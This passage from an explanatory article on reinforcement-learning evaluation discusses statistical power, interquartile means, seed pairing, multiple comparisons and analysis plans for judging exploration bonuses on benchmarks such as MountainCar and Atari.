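Fisher's exact test works directly with the counts. Suppose the baseline succeeds in three of five runs and the agent with a bonus in all five. There are 45 ways to choose which two of the ten runs failed, and in 20 of them, 10 for each method, both failures belong to the same method. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 20/45, or 0.44.

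The next table keeps the observed success rates at 60% and 100% and increases the number of runs. The last column gives the chance that a new experiment would reach p < 0.05 if those were the true rates.

| Runs per method | Successes | p-value | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and 5 | 0.44 | 9% |
| 10 | 6 and 10 | 0.09 | 37% |
| 20 | 12 and 20 | 0.003 | 95% |

With five runs, a researcher would miss this large difference more than nine times out of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as a rise from 40% to 60%, the researcher would need about 95 runs per method, by the usual normal approximation.

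If the baseline always fails, fewer successes are enough. The bonus has to succeed in at least four of five runs, five of ten, or five of twenty to reach p < 0.05. With three runs each, comparing success counts can't reach significance, since even three successes against three failures gives p = 0.10. A test that ranks the returns has the same limit. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but it relies on an assumption about the scores that three runs are too few to check. Several of the RLeXplore comparisons used three runs per method.

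The researcher has to define success before looking at the results, for example as reaching the goal in at least half of the final test episodes. Otherwise they could easily pick the cut-off that favours the new method.

### MountainCar with three runs and with ten

Li and colleagues ran into this problem on MountainCar, a small task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A run scores −200 if it never learns to reach the top, and the DQN baseline scored −200 in every run. A first test of the new program used three training seeds and gave a mean of −178.6, because two of the three runs failed. With ten seeds, the mean was −144.9 and eight runs succeeded.

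The new program was ahead with both three runs and ten, but its apparent gain rose from 21 points to 55. The strength of the evidence changed even more. Fisher's test gives p = 1 for one success in three against none in three, and p = 0.0007 for eight in ten against none in ten. If the true success rate is 80%, at least two of three runs will fail about 10% of the time, so the bad first sample was not especially rare.

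Li and colleagues used ten runs on MountainCar but only three on their other tasks, some of which have the same problem. On a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, they report a 167% improvement in mean return. That figure comes from two successful runs out of three for the new program and one out of three for the baseline, which is no real evidence of a difference.

### How an interquartile mean can hide a success

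Suppose an agent trained with an exploration bonus reaches the reward in two of ten runs on a task that no earlier method has solved. If each success scores 1 and each failure 0, the mean is 0.2. Calculating the interquartile mean involves dropping the two lowest and two highest scores, which removes both successes, so the average of the remaining six runs is 0.

The interquartile mean leaves out unusual scores by design, but a rare success may be exactly what an exploration method was built to produce. It can also hide rare failures. In Li and colleagues' ten MountainCar runs, the interquartile mean is −134.6, and neither of the two failed runs affects it.

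Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure for scores pooled over a suite, where a single task has less influence. It can still miss a gain on the hardest task. Suppose a suite has four tasks with ten runs each, and every run on a task gets the same score:

| Summary | Without bonus: 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | With bonus: 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.525 | 0.625 |
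| Optimality gap | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0 | 0.4 |

With the bonus, the agent partly solves a task it couldn't solve before, but the interquartile mean doesn't change because that task's scores are still in the bottom quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out.

On a success-or-failure task, the probability of improvement equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the success rates. Raising the rate from 0 to 20% gives 0.6, and from 0 to 40% gives 0.7. Agarwal and colleagues mention 0.75 as a threshold for a meaningful improvement, which would require a rise of more than 50 percentage points. That seems far too strict for a task that nobody could solve before.

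A performance profile preserves the rare successes, since its height between 0 and 1 is the success rate. For a single task, reporting the number of successes and runs is simpler. Two successes in ten runs against none in ten gives p = 0.47, so the two successes are a reason to do more runs but not yet good evidence that the bonus works. If the same rates held over 30 runs per method, p would be 0.02.

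### Using the same seeds for both methods

Researchers often give two methods the same list of training seeds, hoping to make the comparison fairer. Pairing runs in this way increases precision only if their scores tend to rise and fall together. With N pairs, the variance of the difference between the means is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / N

where ρ is the correlation within pairs. If the two methods vary equally and ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. If ρ is zero, it saves nothing.

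For training seeds, ρ is probably close to zero. A bonus changes the agent's actions almost immediately, and from then on the two runs use the same random numbers in different situations. Agarwal and colleagues found only a small correlation even between two sets of 100 runs with the same algorithm and seeds, because graphics processors introduced differences between them. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats scores as unpaired. A paired t-test can make a real difference harder to detect here, because with five runs per method t has to exceed 2.78, compared with 2.31 in an unpaired test.

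Sharing levels is more useful, because a maze with a distant goal is likely to be hard for both methods. It also prevents one method from getting easier levels, which matters because Keshari found that the draw of test levels could decide whether a difference was significant. UPMC's undated course slides, *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, also suggest fixing the environment seed while varying the agent's seed. But if all runs share one level, the result applies only to that level.

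### Many comparisons and extra runs

Each additional comparison increases the chance of a false positive. The RLeXplore table for Atari compares seven bonuses with PPO on five games, for a total of 35 comparisons. If none of the bonuses had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 83%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 35 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0014. The correction is simple, but it makes real differences harder to detect. If seven bonuses were each compared on one task with a baseline that always fails, using ten runs per method, a bonus would need seven successes to be significant, rather than the five needed without the correction.

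Comparisons with a shared baseline are not independent, because an unlucky set of baseline runs makes every bonus look better than it is, so it makes sense to give the baseline extra runs. If all methods vary equally, the comparisons are most precise when the baseline gets about √k times as many runs as each of the k bonuses, or 2.6 times as many for seven bonuses.

Adding runs after seeing the results also raises the false-positive rate. A researcher might start with five runs, find p = 0.08, and add more until p falls below 0.05. With five equally spaced checks at that threshold, the false-positive rate for normally distributed scores rises from 5% to about 14%. Adding runs only where the new method did poorly is worse, because the researcher never retests its lucky results.

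*AdaStop* (2023) presents a test that adds runs in stages until it can separate the algorithms, while controlling the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons. This can save computing when the difference is large. The UPMC slides mention the test alongside a rule of thumb that 15 runs are usually enough. Fifteen is reasonable for a difference of about one standard deviation, but too low for many success-or-failure results.

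### A repeatable run is not a repeatable finding

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) measured how much variation a fixed seed hides, using a robot simulator they built to be fully deterministic. They trained PPO to make a drone hover, first five times with the same seed and then with five different seeds.

| Training seeds | Mean final return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same in all five runs | 18.43 | 0.00 |
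| Different in each run | 18.08 | 1.27 |

The five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint, which is good evidence that the simulator and the training code are deterministic. But they count as only one run for judging how well PPO learns to hover, so their standard deviation of zero doesn't measure the uncertainty in PPO's average return. The runs with different seeds give a 95% interval of roughly 16.5 to 19.7 for that average.

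A standard list of seeds for the whole field would not solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it may favour some algorithms over others.

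## Planning and reporting the whole comparison

The right number of runs, like every other choice in a benchmark, depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Suppose the claim is that an exploration bonus helps an agent find a rare reward in one fixed maze. Twenty runs with the bonus and twenty without, at 25 million steps each, could settle the question in a total of one billion steps. No experiment could settle the claim that the bonus improves agents in general. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 guide in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, researchers would first have to define the range of problems such a claim covers, and even then testing it would probably require too much computation.

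A testable claim states the conditions it covers, such as the Atari suite with sticky actions after 200 million frames. How much a result under those conditions reveals about other problems is an open question. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which discusses benchmark choice using the simulated robot Hopper, concludes that researchers still need to work out what their benchmarks represent.

Many exploration papers claim that an ordinary agent cannot find the reward and that a bonus solves the problem. A researcher needs only one successful combination of settings to show that the bonus can work, but has to search through many to show that the ordinary agent fails, because a different learning rate might have let it find the reward. The guide therefore advises spending more experimental effort on the baseline than on the new method. Researchers tend to do the opposite because they know their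 own method best.

A claim that a method works reliably needs a different measure from a claim about its average. A confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, even if some agents always fail. The guide suggests a tolerance interval, a range of scores meant to contain a stated share of the agents a method would produce. If nothing is assumed about how scores are distributed, it takes 46 runs for the range from the worst score to the best to cover 90% of agents with 95% confidence.

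### Ranking methods or explaining them

Researchers disagree about what benchmarks are for. Agarwal and colleagues want better rankings. They note that five runs on each of 50 or so Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days, so most groups will continue to use three to ten runs. Researchers also use scores across a suite to find promising methods, and misleading scores waste their effort. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping the suite-wide comparison but reporting robust summaries, such as the interquartile mean, with bootstrap intervals.

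Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that a few runs can support a ranking. They ran eight algorithms on fourteen small environments, about 334,000 times for each algorithm-environment pair, to get nearly exact averages. They then sampled from these results to create 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, and counted how often the 95% intervals missed the true values. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only above 100 runs per pair according to the main text, or at 50 according to a figure caption. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

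Agarwal and colleagues found that as few as ten runs per game gave good intervals over 26 games, but they checked the interval for one agent at a time. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, which is a stricter test. They also scaled each score by the other algorithms' estimated averages, which adds error. Their figure of 100 runs therefore shows that ranking many similar algorithms can take many runs, but it is a poor minimum for every comparison. In their own tests, fewer runs were enough when the algorithms were far apart.

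They also object that a ranking doesn't explain why a method works, which would be true even with unlimited compute. They recommend "scientific testing", their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm behaves. In their example, which is about exploration, an agent moves through four connected rooms with two goals, one worth 5 points and ten steps from the start, the other worth 10 points and 17 steps from the start. The agent earns a count bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of times it has taken that action in that state. They tried six values of β from 0 to 5, with 100 runs each.

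A larger β made the agent spread its visits more evenly, but this effect weakened as the bonus faded. When β was too low, the agent settled for the nearby goal. At β = 5, it almost completely ignored both goals until the bonus had shrunk. Jordan and colleagues conclude that β has to be set according to the size of the task rewards, including those at poor goals. An ordinary benchmark with one tuned β would have shown only whether that value worked.

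They also tested restarts, which begin each episode in a state the agent has visited before and favor rarely visited states. Agents with restarts spent more time in the far room than agents with the bonus alone, whatever the value of β. This helps explain why returning to distant states can work so well, though restarts require a simulator that can place the agent in those states, as with Go-Explore's saved games.

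A finding from four rooms may not hold for an agent that learns from images, because its network might incorrectly identify which states are new. Jordan and colleagues accept this and recommend testing the network's role separately. For environments that take too much compute to run many times, they suggest saving a partly trained agent, continuing briefly with one exploration method, measuring the result, then restoring the saved agent and trying another method. This takes little compute, but it measures only short-term effects in one agent.

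Castro also wants research to focus on understanding. Besides separate tuning games, analysis of individual games and a stated reason for the training length, Castro advises researchers to do the following:

- State how the code corresponds to the mathematical problem, including frame skip, action set and what ends an episode.
- Report the discount factor used in training and the one used in scoring.
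- Prefer benchmarks that are varied, well understood, easy to extend and free of experimenter bias.

The discount factor is easy to overlook in exploration research. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 350 steps away is worth 3% of its full value to the agent. With 0.999, it is worth 70%. If a new method changes both the bonus and the discount factor, the discount factor could account for much of the gain. Benchmark scores are usually undiscounted, so they measure a different objective from the one the agent was trained on.

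The two sides partly agree. Castro, who co-authored the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, recommends confidence intervals and full distributions of returns alongside analysis of individual games. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea works outside a controlled test, if researchers make weaker claims from them. The two sides still disagree about whether a suite-wide ranking should be the main result. The case against making it the main result is strong for exploration bonuses, because large gains in a few games can cancel large losses elsewhere. However, someone choosing a default method for unknown tasks still needs suite-wide results.

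### What a budget can buy

The two aims lead to very different experiments, and the table compares a broad design with a narrow one. The GPU time is based on four GPU-days per run, the rate implied by Agarwal and colleagues' figure, and newer hardware would need less. The detectable difference is the gap between two methods that a t-test on one game would find 80% of the time, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

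| | Broad design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60 | 12 |
| Methods, including the baseline | 6 | 2 |
| Runs per method and game | 5 | 20 |
| Total runs | 1,800 | 480 |
| Frames, at 200 million per run | 360 billion | 96 billion |
| GPU-days | 7,200 | 1,900 |
| Comparisons with the baseline | 300 | 12 |
| Detectable difference in one game | 2.0 standard deviations | 0.9 standard deviations |

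The broad design has the same dimensions as Taïga and colleagues' main Atari experiment and can show how a method performs across the suite. A difference between two methods is significant only if one of them leads in at least 39 of the 60 games. NoisyNets finished above epsilon-greedy in 44 games and the CTS bonus did so in only 18, so both results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The broad design can't establish a difference in a single game where runs either succeed or fail. Even if all five runs succeed with one method and all five fail with the other, p is 0.008, while the Bonferroni threshold for 300 comparisons is 0.00017. The narrow design can establish a difference if, for example, the baseline succeeds in 12 of 20 runs and the bonus in all 20, because p is then 0.003, just below the threshold of 0.004 for twelve comparisons.

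But the narrow design can't rank several bonuses or provide evidence about the other 48 games. If all twelve of its games have sparse rewards, it could miss a collapse in an easy game. Twenty runs can also miss rare failures. The guide describes DQN agents that failed badly in about 5% of runs on a small task called PuddleWorld. At that rate, ten runs would include no such failure 60% of the time, and twenty runs 36% of the time.

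A mixed design covers more of these gaps. After the narrow experiment, the researcher could run the same two methods five times in each of the other 48 games. This adds 480 runs, for a total of 192 billion frames, about half as many as the broad design requires. The extra runs would be too few to give a firm result for any one game, but they could reveal a pattern of harm across games.

None of these totals includes tuning. Testing 20 settings on three tuning games, with three runs per setting on each game, takes 180 runs per method. That adds 72 billion frames for two methods and 216 billion for six, so comparing fewer methods reduces the frames needed for both tuning and the main comparison.

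If the budget is too small for the planned experiment, the guide recommends choosing a different experiment rather than reducing the number of runs. It compares this to an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat and would have to study something else. An exploration researcher without the budget for Atari could instead make a careful claim about MiniGrid.

### Designing the experiment around a prediction

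*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises starting with a small diagnostic environment that isolates the problem the method is supposed to solve. RiverSwim, for example, tests whether an agent settles too early for a poor policy. The researcher should be able to predict the outcome with confidence, because a surprise in a small task is easier to investigate than one in Atari. Established benchmarks come next, mainly as a check that nothing is broken.

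The guide is more cautious about new benchmarks and altered versions of old ones. Researchers who adjust an environment until their agent learns may unintentionally tailor it to that agent. Mountain Car once let episodes run for thousands of steps, but a later version stopped them after 200, which made the task easier for agents with neural networks. A short limit also hides how badly the worst agents do. Castro gives a related reason for keeping Atari. Professional designers made the games for people and had no learning algorithm to favour.

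A time limit can also lead to a programming error. If the code treats running out of time as a true ending, the agent learns that no further reward was available from that point. When the agent loses a point for each step, it then overestimates the value of states far from the goal. The guide recommends either discarding the last step or estimating the reward that would have followed.

The guide's case study shows how much an omitted detail can matter. It repeats a published comparison of SAC with an older algorithm, DDPG, on the HalfCheetah robot, using 30 runs instead of the original five. When the experimenters followed the paper's description, SAC scored below the published result. Several examples in the released code began training with 10,000 random actions, which the paper didn't mention. Adding this phase brought SAC's average close to the published one, but its runs still varied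 more than the published ones.

The experimenters came closest to the published curves when they kept only the best five of the 30 runs. They call this bad practice and did it only to test the explanation. They also found better settings for DDPG. Without the random phase, DDPG with these settings was competitive with SAC and probably better. The omitted detail was a simple form of exploration, so researchers who gave it to only one of two methods could easily credit the gain to something else.

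Retraining with fresh seeds after tuning prevents an inflated score, but the guide notes that it doesn't show whether the search picked the best setting. The guide proposes resampling the tuning runs many times, choosing the winner each time, and reporting how much the winning score varies. This captures the uncertainty of the search but doesn't fully remove the bias, because each repetition still takes the highest of several noisy averages.

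### Writing the analysis plan first

The guide warns against running an experiment without a hypothesis and then looking for a measure on which the new method wins. Its example of a prediction to write down beforehand is that the new algorithm will need fewer steps to reach its first positive reward. This prediction suits exploration research well because it tests what the exploration bonus is supposed to do, whereas a higher final score could have other causes.

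Keshari's plan for the Procgen study is a useful model, even though it came after a first look at the results. It specified the tests, the comparisons to correct together, the conditions for stopping, and how close two scores had to be to count as equivalent. The margin was 0.25 points or 10% of the random floor, whichever was larger. If a policy was neither significantly different from the floor nor demonstrably within the margin, Keshari called it "not distinguishable". Keshari later added an exploratory test and wrote down how to interpret it before running it.

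Exploration papers need such a margin whenever they claim that a bonus does no harm in easy games, because a non-significant difference after five runs could still hide a large loss. A plan should also set out what to do when training breaks down. The guide warns against discarding a broken run or repeating it with another seed, because the method itself may have caused the breakdown.

### Sharing runs and recording versions

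A plan is more useful if other researchers can check the results against it. Agarwal and colleagues ask authors to publish the score of every run so others can calculate a different summary later. These scores are especially useful for exploration, where an interquartile mean might leave out a rare success.

Open RL Benchmark contains 72,000 hours of tracked experiments from twelve libraries, according to Huang and colleagues. It stores each run's returns, losses and changing settings over the course of training, so someone investigating a suspicious baseline can check, for example, whether its policy stopped varying its actions too early.

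Libraries in the collection use different names and test procedures, so two records with similar labels may measure different things. The collection also lacks a version history for its runs, so anyone who reuses a run should save a copy of its data.

Each record also pins the library versions, which matters for tasks like AntMaze, where an update changed when the agent received its reward. The version of the experiment's own code needs to be pinned too. Keshari identified the exact saved version, file and line behind every entry in the Procgen audit, so readers can check the code as it was at the time.

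### Faster simulators

Faster simulation makes it practical to do more runs. CRAX, the robot benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, runs thousands of copies of an environment on one graphics processor. On two tasks it reached about one million steps per second, so simulating a 500-million-step run could take as little as eight minutes, excluding learning time. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, compared with an estimated time of nearly a year on an older benchmark.

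The speed also made it practical to test more settings, which changed a ranking. On a task called Point Push, lowering the PPO setting that limits the size of each policy update raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. They overtook FOCOPS, one of the two strongest methods in the main comparison, a change that more runs at the original setting would not have revealed.

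A fast simulator may not support every task. For instance, the physics software behind CRAX lacks some types of collision. Craftax and accelerated versions of small Atari-like games offer similar speedups for exploration experiments, but their results don't replace a test on the environment named in the claim.

### Whether papers follow the advice

The available evidence suggests that many papers don't plan and report the whole comparison. Jordan and colleagues surveyed reinforcement-learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and classified the experiments in the 144 that were not mainly theoretical. A paper could contain more than one kind of experiment.

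| Type of experiment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the performance of methods | 131 | 91% |
| Varies or removes parts of a method | 73 | 51% |
| Tests how a method works | 51 | 35% |
| Gives qualitative examples | 49 | 34% |

The survey shows which experiments researchers ran but not how well they ran them. Agarwal and colleagues cite 18 earlier papers that used Atari 100k, 15 of which had only three or five runs per game. Huang and colleagues reviewed the learning curves in a selection of influential papers and found no consistent format. The shaded band around a curve could be a standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range of runs or a confidence interval, and some papers didn't explain it.

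Recent papers vary in how many runs they use. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues used ten in their main experiments, while Li and colleagues used three on most tasks. These papers are too few to show a trend, and none of the surveys compares practice before and after the advice appeared or looks at exploration papers separately.

Agarwal and colleagues see incentives as a barrier because more rigorous work usually leads to more modest claims. They suggest that conferences and reviewers should require better evaluation. NeurIPS has used a reproducibility checklist since 2019, and the 2021 version included a question about error bars. But an author who reports an interval from only three runs can truthfully answer yes. The guide adds that reviewers make the problem worse when they reject papers for not beating the best score on a standard benchmark.

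### A table for planning or judging a study

| Choice | What to state | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tasks it covers, and whether it concerns the average or reliability | The conclusion is general, but the test used one maze or game |
| Environments | How and when the researcher chose them, and which were for tuning | One game supplies nearly all of the gain |
| Reward rarity | How often random play and the untrained agent find the reward | The baseline finds the reward easily |
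| Rules | Sticky actions, frame skip, time limit, lives and discount factors | The table mixes scores from different rules |
| Levels | Their number, their seeds and whether they change between episodes | The result depends on one unusually easy or hard level |
| Unseen levels | Both returns, the action rule and the random floor | The gap is small because both scores are near the floor |
| Baseline | Its settings, its share of the tuning and a check against public runs | It scores far below public runs under the same rules |
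| Bonus | Its inputs, scaling, weight and schedule | The best weight is at the edge of the search, or only the new method has an extra component |
| Runs | The number per method, the reason for it and the use of fresh seeds | The researcher added runs only after disappointing results |
| Statistics | Results for each task, success counts and an interval for the difference | Another reasonable summary reverses the ranking |
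| Analysis plan | Its date, the prediction, the main comparison and any later changes | The measure or the list of games changed without explanation |
| Records | Exact code and library versions, and data from every run | The paper offers only smoothed curves with unexplained shading |
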